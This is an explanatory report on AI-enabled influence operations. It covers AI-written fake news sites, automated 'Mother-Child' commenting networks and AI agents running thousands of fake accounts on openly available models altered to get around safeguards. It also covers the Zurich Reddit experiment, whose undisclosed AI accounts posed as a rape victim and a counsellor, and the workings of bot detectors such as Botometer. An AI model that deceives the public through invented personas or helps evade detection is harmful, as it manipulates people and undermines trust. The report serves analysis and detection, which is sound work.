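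Operators can also buy accounts. The network run from France and Spain seems to have got some of its fake profiles from account farms, businesses that produce accounts for sale. Meta also found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were letting them age. It treats these accounts as a fraud problem and doesn't connect them to any influence operation, but they show how large the supply of aged accounts can be.

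### Writing

The largest user of AI for writing was LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic caught selling political influence. The agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles were original, and others were real news stories that Claude rewrote with a political slant. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, or add politics to stories that had none. It always specified the same output format, length limits and number of links in its prompts so that software could publish the articles automatically.

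People decided on the slant of the articles, which seems to have depended on who was paying. The articles appeared under the names of journalists who did not exist. Despite the volume, most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that it calls "Dark Clark". The operators used a fabricated identity to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The center recruited local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of the material it published was their own research, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate leaked documents. They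 mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the activity seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

A search for AI-written text would have missed most of what the Social Research Center published, because people wrote it. The writers were acting in good faith, which made the centre look genuine to anyone who contacted them.

Operators in Iran used ChatGPT more as an editor and agent, having it edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media outlets published under the names of fake journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). OpenAI calls this operation "Bogus Bylines". The editors who accepted the articles unknowingly took part in it.

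Translation is one of the most common uses of AI in these operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in both Chinese and English. One of their campaigns was about American data centres.

Language models are less dependable in languages with little training data. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) note that models perform much worse in African languages than in English. Even a grammatically fluent text may not persuade people in a particular political setting. The researchers expect operators to keep relying on local people for language, cultural knowledge and credibility. But the same lack of data weakens automated moderation and detection, so clumsy text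 in these languages may still escape notice.

Schroeder and colleagues also cite a study of one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, researchers detected no loss of credibility, although readers can find an article credible without changing their minds.

### Commenting and boosting

Meta's clearest example of automated commenting is an Israeli network that seems to have sold influence to several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network also operated on TikTok, X and its own websites. It targeted audiences in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Iran, Angola, Gabon and Togo.

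The operators of one campaign used an arrangement they called "Mother-Child". They first created main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic groups, then set up clusters of cheaper, automated accounts around them. Software connected the clusters to an AI company's model through its API. The model wrote comments that fitted each post, and the automated accounts published them. The comments made a post look popular, which helped it reach real users.

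The bots on #Syria in 2011 posted from a fixed set of messages. Replies tailored to each post don't repeat in the same way, so searching for copied text is less likely to find them. The network still needed many accounts to behave alike around the same few main accounts, and that pattern is harder to vary than the wording.

People seem to have supplied the political content, which varied by country. Ahead of France's 2026 municipal elections, the network created brands that attacked candidates and warned of the country's "Islamization". It spread partisan material in Togo and Gabon, criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims in Britain, France and Australia. It also aimed a small cluster of bots at New York City's mayoral campaign.

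About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, and it spent only about $100 on ads. Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real people. A network that runs more than a thousand fake accounts can easily supply some of its own followers, so the follower count is a poor measure of its audience.

The network run from France and Spain used paid ads in place of the automated commenters that the Israeli firm used. It had 24 Pages with about 184,200 followers and spent around $21,400 on ads. Its operators ran patriotic but non-political ads to build an audience, then posted political material to it. Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

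Customers can also buy artificial popularity directly. The Turkish company's platform for Malaysia managed more than 1,000 fake X accounts. It kept them looking ordinary for a time before using them. A setting controlled how many artificial views each target should get, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Anthropic couldn't confirm how many views the accounts delivered.

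Operations still reach the most people through real institutions and real people with an audience. OpenAI checked the effects claimed by the Russian and Iranian operators in October's cases and found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite or television. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community, to six. The Central African operation scored four because it was on FM radio every day, while the French agency's 70 websites scored two.

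Some operators try to reach other users' followers on the platforms. An Iranian network posing as American activists, students and graphic designers tagged real journalists and politicians in its posts and asked them to collaborate on content. The network had 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers. Another variant is cyborg propaganda, in which an organiser uses AI to write messages and recruits real people to post them.

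### Measuring results

Operators use AI to measure their success, but the figures often reflect their own activity. The Turkish company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that tracked likes and views for each target. The dashboards showed totals in the millions for one senior Malaysian official's account, but the fake accounts had generated those likes and views, so the totals did not measure whether any Malaysians had noticed the activity.

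The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on their work for superiors, according to NPR. Operators claimed in such reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The reports help investigators see what an operation was trying to do, but their claims of success need checking because people reporting to their bosses have reason to exaggerate.

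Dialog has tried to measure opinion more directly. With a Russian public relations firm, it ran a network of 69 Facebook accounts and 58 Pages aimed at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. In the United States, the network placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, on news sites that publish for a fee. It advertised these alongside genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him while running surveys that asked whether Americans viewed him positively.

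The network's surveys often used leading, emotional questions, and it advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics. One set, aimed at Moldova, appeared under the name of a fictitious research institute. The operators used the surveys both to gather information and as propaganda, so the results are unreliable even for the operators' own use in measuring success.

### Doppelganger, which kept posting in bulk

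Despite the spread of AI, some operations still rely mainly on volume rather than on believable personas and careful conversation. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, constantly replaces its websites, which imitate real ones, and tries to place its material on as many services as possible.

Since late 2024, Doppelganger has mostly run image ads with a few words and no links on Meta's platforms. It builds no audience and puts little effort into its accounts. Meta says its automated systems usually block the ads before anybody sees them. The campaign stopped suddenly in late January 2026, resumed in March with the same methods, targeting Hungary before its election, and returned to targeting France and Germany in late May.

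The Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company that Meta links to Doppelganger, also started smaller campaigns with their own brands and targets. One posed as local news media for audiences in the EU and Ukraine, using 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts. About 1,300 accounts followed its Pages. The US Justice Department has tied Dialog to Doppelganger's early infrastructure, and Meta found that Dialog's recent work and Doppelganger had used the same contractor. Dialog's Armenian network, with Ani and her videos, therefore came from the same group of connected organisations as the crude image ads.

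Meta says its enforcement caused the change by forcing the operators to adapt, and that it made their campaigns worse. That may be right, but Meta has an interest in saying so, and the smaller campaigns look better made than the original. Operators may also have kept up bulk posting because it takes little effort to run alongside their other work. Either way, an analyst who assumes that all operations now hide behind convincing personas will miss a lot of activity that looks much as it did ten years ago.

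### The dispute over autonomy

Most of the operations above used AI for particular tasks, and people linked those tasks together. An AI agent can do some of that linking. It is a program built around a language model that can operate software and work through a task in steps without a person prompting each one.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. Investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, US officials told the newspaper that these were among the first cases in which agents based on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating the messages. The groups had downloaded openly available models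 and altered them to get around safeguards.

One of the firms is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The investigation found that IntelEye had operated about 1,000 AI-run accounts that posted about Israel's coming elections, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for defensive research, to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse.

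Sellek confirmed much of the factual account. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, that only about 1,000 had worked, and that the agents had left comments to boost engagement, with little success. So the disagreement about IntelEye is mostly over its purpose. Posting on both sides could fit either an experiment or an attempt to stir up an argument, and users who read the comments had no way to tell which it was.

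His description also qualifies the claim about "every stage", at least for this company. People bought the accounts, chose the model and decided to give the agents control, while the agents did the commenting.

No public evidence connects IntelEye to the Israeli network in Meta's August report, and Meta did not name the firm behind that network. Both cases involve Israeli companies and automated comments, but selling engagement is common enough that two companies could have arrived at the same method.

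Schroeder and colleagues, writing in October, see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as several AI agents that have lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens around them, and pursue an influence goal together with some independence. A large volume of AI-written posts does not meet this definition, nor does a set of accounts that repost central messages on a schedule. They sort AI-enabled operations into four levels, and the right-hand column lists cases at the level where the public evidence seems to place them.

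| Level | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing | People run the operation and use a model to draft, translate or vary messages | The radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts keep separate identities, and people still largely direct them | The French agency's news sites and commenting accounts |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns US officials described |
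| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves | None documented |

The Israeli network that Meta reported probably belongs on the second level. Its comments responded to posts, but Meta reports no sign that the software changed its own tactics when something failed.

The dispute arises partly because the two sides are describing different things. Agents can open accounts, write posts and coordinate the messages while a person decides the goal and changes the plan. US officials could be right that agents handled every stage of such a campaign, and Schroeder and colleagues could be right that it was not fully autonomous. The two positions still conflict over scale, because hundreds of agents running thousands of accounts would be a substantial operation.

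Meta's evidence falls between the two. Meta reports a shift towards automated systems that produce and distribute content with little human work per item, and The Jerusalem Post quotes this passage in support of the Times's findings. In the same report, Meta says it has not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale, and that human and organisational bottlenecks still limit full automation. The report mainly covers the first half of 2026, so it would not show a rapid change over the summer.

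The officials' claim is specific, and IntelEye's reply supports part of it. For the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, readers must rely on unnamed officials, because no published logs show which decisions the agents made and which people made. Schroeder and colleagues reason from a lack of evidence, but evidence in this field tends to emerge late, as it did with the Internet Research Agency.

Operations that run downloaded models on their own computers are harder to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe their cases in detail because they could read the operators' requests, but operators who run a model themselves send no requests to either company. Outside investigators then have to work from the accounts' behaviour on the platforms, unless an insider talks or the police seize the machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware produced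 short political messages in the voices of set personas, though nobody has tested that method in a real campaign.

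## How accounts use tone and group identity to draw people in

An influence operation reaches the public only if strangers reply to its posts and share them, and usually they don't. In *Black trolls matter*, Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022) studied 5.2 million tweets, excluding retweets, from accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency. About 80% got no retweets and 93% got no replies.

Two practices make an account more likely to draw people in. Tone modulation means adjusting anger, warmth, humour or formality to suit the audience and the moment. The same account might joke about Mondays in the morning and write angrily about a police shooting in the evening. Identity-driven engagement means posing as a member of a group, so that the account can say "we" to people who would ignore an outsider.

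### Why these posts get answers

Posts that make people angry draw them in better than spam, such as the bots' tweets on #Syria, which gives readers little to respond to. According to earlier research reviewed in *Measuring the Effect of Russian Internet Research Agency Information Operations* (Gallacher and Heerdink, 2019), people share posts more often when the posts provoke moral outrage. They also trust false information more readily if it makes them angry and fits what they already believe.

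A speaker's identity changes how readers weigh a claim. If a stranger says that Black Lives Matter does more harm than good, readers take it as an opinion, but if he adds that he is a Black man, it becomes a kind of testimony that people who disagree find harder to dismiss. Readers who share the identity have another reason to pass the post on, because retweeting it shows their own followers where they stand. An operator can also pose as a member of a group to damage it. Gallacher and Heerdink describe accounts that provoke people while posing as their opponents, which leaves a bad impression of the whole opposing side.

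An account's tone has to suit its persona. *Keeping it Authentic* (Swed, Dassanayaka and Volchenkov, 2024) gives the example of an account posing as a local news outlet in Missouri, which can't tell its followers about a broken heart without revealing that it is fake.

Comments can also attract more engagement to the post they appear under. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a study of CommentRobot, a bot that uses a language model to comment on users' posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. The study found that posts with a comment from the bot drew more engagement from the user's peers. The bot was not part of an influence operation, but the finding helps explain why the Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 put so much effort into automated comments.

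### The Internet Research Agency's characters

The Internet Research Agency is the best-documented case, because Twitter and Reddit identified its accounts and researchers could read what they had posted. Its staff gave the accounts consistent characters. For instance, @samirgooden promoted the Green Party and attacked Senator Ted Cruz for denying climate change, while @traceyhappymom played hashtag games and wrote about hating Mondays and watching television.

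Researchers call posts like Tracey's "camouflage" because they push no agenda and only make the character look like a rounded person. Swed and colleagues cite an estimate that camouflage made up over half of the trolls' activity. That estimate fits the quota of non-political posts that the former employee Ludmila Savchuk described.

The Reddit account blacktolive mixed popular causes with attacks on Hillary Clinton. It criticised the different ways Americans respond to the deaths of Black people and of police officers, and shared a petition for an elected oversight agency. It also posted "Hillary's War on Black Americans" to several forums, including one for Clinton's supporters. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Analyzing Five Alleged IRA Reddit Accounts*, by an anonymous student, suggests that the account may have used the uncontroversial posts to recruit supporters from the movement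 behind those causes. Whatever the motive, anyone who followed the account for its posts on policing would also have seen the ones about Clinton.

Freelon and colleagues measured how much attention such characters drew. Earlier researchers had sorted the Agency's accounts into types, such as "Right Troll", "Left Troll", "NewsFeed" and "Fearmonger", which spread false news stories. Three coders reread the profiles and a sample of tweets from the 218 Left Trolls. The researchers moved 107 of these accounts, almost half, to a separate category because at least two coders judged each to be posing as Black.

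Of the tweets by these 107 accounts, 75.1% got at least one like, 73.1% at least one retweet and 42.9% at least one reply. Accounts posing as conservatives came a distant second on all three measures. The same organisation also ran the Fearmonger accounts, but 98.5% of their tweets got no likes.

| Identity the accounts presented | Accounts | Likes, retweets and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 400 | 25.0 million |
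| Black activist | 107 | 22.7 million |
| Other left-leaning | 111 | 4.6 million |

The Black-presenting accounts sent little more than a third as many tweets as the conservative ones but drew roughly two and a half times as many reactions per tweet. They still drew more after Freelon and colleagues statistically controlled for factors such as follower numbers, tweet length and images.

The researchers checked whether the Agency had produced these figures itself by having its accounts retweet one another. The Black, left and right personas each got well under 1% of their retweets and replies from other Agency accounts, but the Fearmongers got almost three-quarters of their retweets from them.

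The figures don't show who responded. An outside bot network could have supplied some of the retweets, and a reply may well be hostile. Freelon and colleagues point to an earlier finding that most people who replied to the Agency's accounts shared the politics those accounts pretended to have, but they don't claim that Black users were more likely than others to engage. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of its subject. The accounts posing as Black activists may have drawn attention partly because many people already cared about police violence, and other accounts that wrote about it might have done well too.

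### Did the Agency change the conversation?

A retweet shows that somebody noticed a post. In a study for a journal of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Gallacher and Heerdink tried to find out whether the Agency's posts changed what genuine users did next.

For Twitter, the researchers started from an archive of 17.3 million tweets about Black Lives Matter, sent between January 2016 and March 2017, and recovered the 55% that were still online. Twitter had already removed the Agency's own tweets. For each day, they placed users along a line according to which popular tweets those users had retweeted. On most days, supporters of the movement fell towards one end and opponents towards the other. The researchers rated a day as more polarised the more clearly its users split into two groups.

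They then added up the Agency's tweets on the subject over periods of one to seven days and checked whether busy periods came before polarised ones. Busy periods did tend to come first, but the correlation was weak. It was strongest, at 0.156, between a week of Agency tweets and polarisation about six days later, which means the two shared about 2.4% of their variation. When the researchers added up four days or fewer, they found no significant correlation at any delay. At the longest delays, some correlations were negative, down to about −0.10.

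Eight of the ten most polarised days came within ten days of a spike, meaning a day with over 100 Agency tweets. But as many as four of the ten could have done so by chance. The archive covers about 14 months and the 16 spikes were spread fairly evenly, so up to 40% of all days fell within ten days of one.

The larger problem is that a news event, such as a police shooting, can set off both a burst of Agency tweets and a bitter week on Twitter, whether or not the tweets add to the bitterness. The Twitter part of the study therefore shows an association but can't establish a cause.

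The Reddit part has a better design. Reddit had left the Agency's posts up, so the researchers could see the replies. They took 826 threads in which Agency accounts had commented and numbered the comments by their position relative to the Agency's, which was zero. Software scored the comments on three scales. Integrative complexity (1 to 7) measures how far a writer considers more than one point of view. Toxicity (0 to 1) measures rudeness, and identity attack (0 to 1) measures hostility to people because of the group they belong to.

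The researchers averaged the scores at each position across the threads. They then fitted a statistical model relating the averages for the 100 comments before the Agency arrived to the averages in threads it had left alone. They used the model to predict what the later scores would have been without the Agency. The estimated effect is the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

Gallacher and Heerdink ran 18 such tests, covering three scales, two conversation lengths, and three sets of forums (political, other, and both together). Four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance.

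| Scale | Forums | Comments after the Agency's | Predicted | Observed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | All | 100 | 1.42 | 1.41 | −1% |
| Integrative complexity | Non-political | 25 | 1.23 | 1.26 | +2% |
| Toxicity | Political | 25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | +3% |
| Identity attack | Non-political | 25 | 0.13 | 0.14 | +10% |

One of the four changes, higher complexity, is an improvement because it means that people considered more points of view. The rises in toxicity and identity attack had disappeared by the hundredth comment.

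Even this design can't rule out that the Agency's staff joined threads just as quarrels were starting, in which case the model would wrongly attribute the quarrels to them. Gallacher and Heerdink argue that small effects can add up when accounts return to the same thread, which is plausible, but they could only model one intervention at a time. They also measured the quality of conversations, which may have little to do with what people believe or how they vote. The study provides some evidence that the Agency's comments made discussions slightly worse for a short time, but no evidence that they did more.

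### Measuring tone and identity in bots and people

The Agency's accounts were run largely by people. Researchers have also studied whether automated accounts use tone and identity differently from ordinary users.

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, compared bots with humans across about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million users, collected around seven events or topics, including elections, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. Bots made up about 20% of users on average, and 43% around the 2020 US election. They used more hashtags and more positive words than humans did. Humans replied more, which requires some understanding of what the other person has said.

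Ng and Carley compared the occupations and similar labels in users' profiles with the subjects of their tweets. Bots tended to tweet about subjects that matched their stated identity, while people often didn't. For example, a bot that calls itself a nurse might tweet only about health, while a real nurse might also tweet about trains and football.

A program called BotHunter sorted the users into bots and humans, so some of the differences may reflect the features BotHunter uses to identify bots. Any bots it misses count as human, and most accounts that paid trolls run by hand would probably be in the human group too.

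Bots and people also differed in tone in Brazil, but the result depends on where researchers draw the line between them. In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018, shortly before the election that Jair Bolsonaro won, to June 2022. Each tweet came with a score from BotometerLite, a lighter version of the Botometer tool, and they repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They scored each tweet's sentiment by looking up its words in a Portuguese dictionary of positive and negative terms, then averaged the sentiment scores by day.

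At the two lower cut-offs for counting an account as a bot, the bots' average sentiment stayed close to neutral, while the average for human users rose and fell with political events. At 0.9, which counts only the most bot-like accounts, the bots' sentiment spiked more sharply than the humans'.

Bal and Pacheco suggest that these accounts may have been more aggressive or more specialised. Another possible explanation is that a stricter cut-off leaves fewer accounts, and an average over fewer tweets varies more from day to day even if nobody has changed their tone. The flat line at the lower cut-offs could also be misleading, because if some bots praise Bolsonaro while others abuse his opponents, the average comes out near neutral although no single account is neutral. Bal and Pacheco point out that many bland retweets can hide a smaller number of sharp messages in the same way.

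The bots also covered fewer subjects. In October 2018, the month of the vote, they kept posting about Bolsonaro, while human users discussed several candidates, voting arrangements and their own feelings about the election.

The two studies disagree about replies. Ng and Carley found replying to be typical of people, but in Brazil, at the 0.9 cut-off, replies rose from about 25% of bots' tweets to nearly 80% after the election, while staying between 20% and 40% of people's tweets. The studies don't agree well on tone either. Ng and Carley's bots leaned positive, while the Brazilian ones were mildly negative at the lowest cut-off. A rule such as "bots are cheerful" or "bots don't reply" therefore can't be assumed to hold from one campaign to another. Both studies found that bots kept to a narrower range of subjects than people, which looks like the more dependable difference.

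Nearly all of the tweets in the two studies date from before ChatGPT, so the results describe bots that mostly repeated and retweeted. Language models can converse, so it is unclear whether tone still helps identify bots.

### What people miss when they talk to an AI

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work in groups of three over text chat on a task such as creative writing or an ethical dilemma. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents, and nobody told the participants. The researchers instructed some agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. Afterwards, the participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure.

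Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also called 27.6% of the human teammates AI, so they did hardly better than guessing. Neither the type of task nor the participants' education or knowledge of AI made a reliable difference.

The conversations still contained plenty of evidence about which teammates were AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on measurements of each teammate's writing and tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups with two humans and one AI, it identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "it") and a more varied vocabulary than the humans. Their writing also scored higher on tone and on how conversational it was.

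The participants hardly used any of this. Their judgments weren't reliably linked to tone, and they took chatty teammates for humans when those teammates were more likely to be AI. They also suspected that teammates who answered quickly were AI. In the groups with one AI, speed didn't distinguish the AI from the humans, and across all the groups the AI agents were, if anything, slower.

Participants noticed how the agents treated them, and it affected their trust. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57 on average, compared with 4.87 for contrarian agents and 5.47 for human teammates. A friendly tone was therefore enough to make an undisclosed AI about as trusted as a person, among people who couldn't tell the AI and human teammates apart.

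A detector might not match the model's success on a social media platform. The model learned from agents that one team had designed, in a chat system built for the experiment, and agents running a different model with different instructions would leave different traces. The participants also didn't know that AI might be present. People who have been warned may do better, though they may also mistake more humans for AI.

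### AI accounts with invented identities on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a field test of such accounts, and their experiment became a scandal. They ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

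Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers had AI models write arguments and posted them through accounts that gave no sign of this. They describe the method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies, for which the models saw only the post itself.
- Personalised replies, for which another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
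- Community-style replies, from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-style ones 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. The gap between AI and human comments is large, but each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human comments included everything people on the forum wrote, even hurried remarks. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. People who post on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, which most social media users haven't.

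Guessing the reader's identity added almost nothing, since the difference between 17% and 18% is well within chance. Hackenburg and Tappin, whose team tested 19 models on 76,977 people, also found that personalisation mattered less than a model's training and instructions. Imitating the community's style seems to have made replies less effective, but the choice of model may explain this, since the researchers used one model for those replies and a combination of three for the others.

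Besides personalising messages to readers, the accounts invented identities for themselves. According to the forum's moderators, whose complaint features in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers did not mention these identities in their abstract. They also didn't randomise them, so nobody can say how many of the deltas were due to the invented identities.

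The moderators objected that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments and that users had never agreed to take part. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Someone who had been raped, or had counselled rape victims, might have confided in one of these accounts.

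The researchers defended the experiment partly by citing oversight. They wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that they had read each comment themselves, ensuring that nothing harmful or unethical was posted. But a university spokesperson said the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, though its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The figures therefore come from an abstract written while the experiment was still running, and they are unlikely to get the scrutiny a full paper would have had.

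The researchers reported in their abstract that no user had ever raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments. However, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

There is little other field evidence. Meta reported two Russian networks with AI-made personas in 2026, and only the one aimed at Armenia gained a sizeable following, so a convincing identity evidently doesn't guarantee an audience. Follower counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

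### What this leaves for a detector

A persona has to stay in character, which leaves a pattern that software can measure. Swed and colleagues call this pattern a "social footprint". They trained a classifier on accounts from known Russian networks, and it recognised the footprint with 88% accuracy. The result shows that the Agency's characters followed recognisable roles, but not that these roles set them apart from genuine users, who have roles too.

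An analyst can also check whether an account covers the range of subjects expected of the person it claims to be. Bots that post about only one subject should stand out. Camouflage posts make a troll's range look more normal, so this check will tend to find automated accounts and miss those that people run with care. It can also flag genuine users, because a real activist may write angrily about nothing but police violence for months. About half of the Agency's accounts labelled "Left Troll" posed as Black, so a classifier trained on them could learn the vocabulary of Black activism and flag real activists. Analysts therefore have to compare suspect accounts with genuine users who care about the same subject.

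Tone is best measured separately for each account, since the Brazilian averages show that a group figure can hide a lot. Yan and colleagues' work suggests that this doesn't always take much text. The teammates in their experiment wrote about ten messages each on average, which was enough for a model that had already been given data from similar agents.

The most successful personas are the hardest to detect by looking at who shared their posts. An analyst looking for Agency accounts that retweeted one another would have found the Fearmongers, who had hardly any other readers. The accounts posing as Black activists got almost all their retweets from outside the Agency, as a popular genuine account would.

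## Testing single accounts for automation

The oldest test examines one account at a time to determine whether software runs it. Botometer, the best-known example, opened to the public in 2014 as BotOrNot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes it as the first bot detector for Twitter that anybody could use. Many later detectors work the same way.

### From an account to a score

As an example, the invented account @Maggie84620175 has a profile describing a retired nurse in Ohio. It is 200 days old, has posted 14,000 times, follows 2,400 accounts and has 120 followers.

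The tool starts by collecting an account's profile, its 200 most recent tweets, and up to 100 recent tweets by other people that mention it, as described in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017). Maggie posts 70 times a day, so her last 200 tweets go back less than three days. If a person wrote her posts until a week ago and a program has written them since, all 200 tweets come from the program.

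Next, the tool turns the data into features. Some are simple enough to work out by hand, and *Exploring social bots* (Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of these. Dividing Maggie's posts by her account's age gives 70 a day, and dividing her followers by the accounts she follows gives 0.05. Botometer's 2017 version calculated 1,150 features in six groups.

| Group | What it covers | Maggie |
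|---|---|---|
| Profile | Account age, posting rate, digits in the name | 200 days, 70 posts a day, eight digits |
| Contacts | Age, popularity and language of the accounts she interacts with | Mostly new accounts with few followers |
| Network | Who retweets and mentions whom, and which hashtags appear together | A small group retweeting one another |
| Timing | Gaps between tweets, retweets and mentions | Half the gaps are under 40 seconds |
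| Content | Length, vocabulary and parts of speech | Short posts that reuse the same words |
| Sentiment | Happiness, excitement, emoticons | Angry almost throughout |

The total is so high partly because one measurement can produce several features. From the gaps between tweets, the tool calculates the shortest, longest, median and average, plus four statistics on how the gaps are spread. One of those four is entropy, which measures unpredictability. A program that posts on a timer produces regular gaps, so their entropy is low.

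The developers trained their classifier on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 accounts they had verified as human. The bots came from an earlier project that used decoy accounts, called honeypots, to attract spammers. The classifier had 100 decision trees. If 68 of them classified an account as a bot, its score was 0.68.

Many users took such a score to mean a 68% chance that the account was a bot. It doesn't, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, explain. It is only the share of trees that classified the account that way. The developers, who wrote this chapter, switched the website to a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage the misreading. In version 3 they also added an actual probability, which they calculated with Bayes' theorem:

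P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. Suppose scores like Maggie's are four times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, the probability that Maggie is one is 80%. If 15% are, as the developers assumed, the probability for the same score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.85), or 41%.

The last step is choosing a cut-off. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, researchers most often use 0.5. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered it to 0.3, partly because bots were becoming more sophisticated, and labelled 21.1% of its accounts as bots. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 in 2018, and a study of German party followers by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger used 0.76. Maggie, with a score of 0.68, would be classified as human in the German study and as a bot in the others.

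### How accurate it was at first

Varol and colleagues reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen bot had a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give 50%. They measured this by cross-validation on the honeypot accounts, which were already several years old.

To test the tool on newer accounts, the researchers picked 3,000 active ones, 300 from each tenth of the score range, and labelled them by hand with four volunteers. The AUC fell to 0.85. The honeypot bots had mostly scored around 0.9, but the newer bots scored mostly around 0.6, much closer to the scores of human accounts. Retraining on both sets brought the AUC back to 0.94. With the best cut-off, the tool wrongly flagged 15% of the accounts labelled human and missed 11% of those labelled bots.

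These figures depend on the labels being correct, but the annotators spent only about 35 seconds on each account, and two annotators agreed 75% of the time. When the developers examined some of the accounts on which the tool and the annotators disagreed, they found that the tool tended to flag people who posted through other apps, retweeted a lot or wrote in several languages, as well as organisations where several staff shared an account.

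Version 4 changed the design to use one classifier for humans and one for each type of bot, with the score taken from the most confident classifier. The developers did this because they had noticed that human accounts resemble one another more than bots do, and that different features identify different types of bot. For example, spam bots tend to use many adjectives, while fake followers, which operators sell to make customers look popular, follow far more accounts than follow them.

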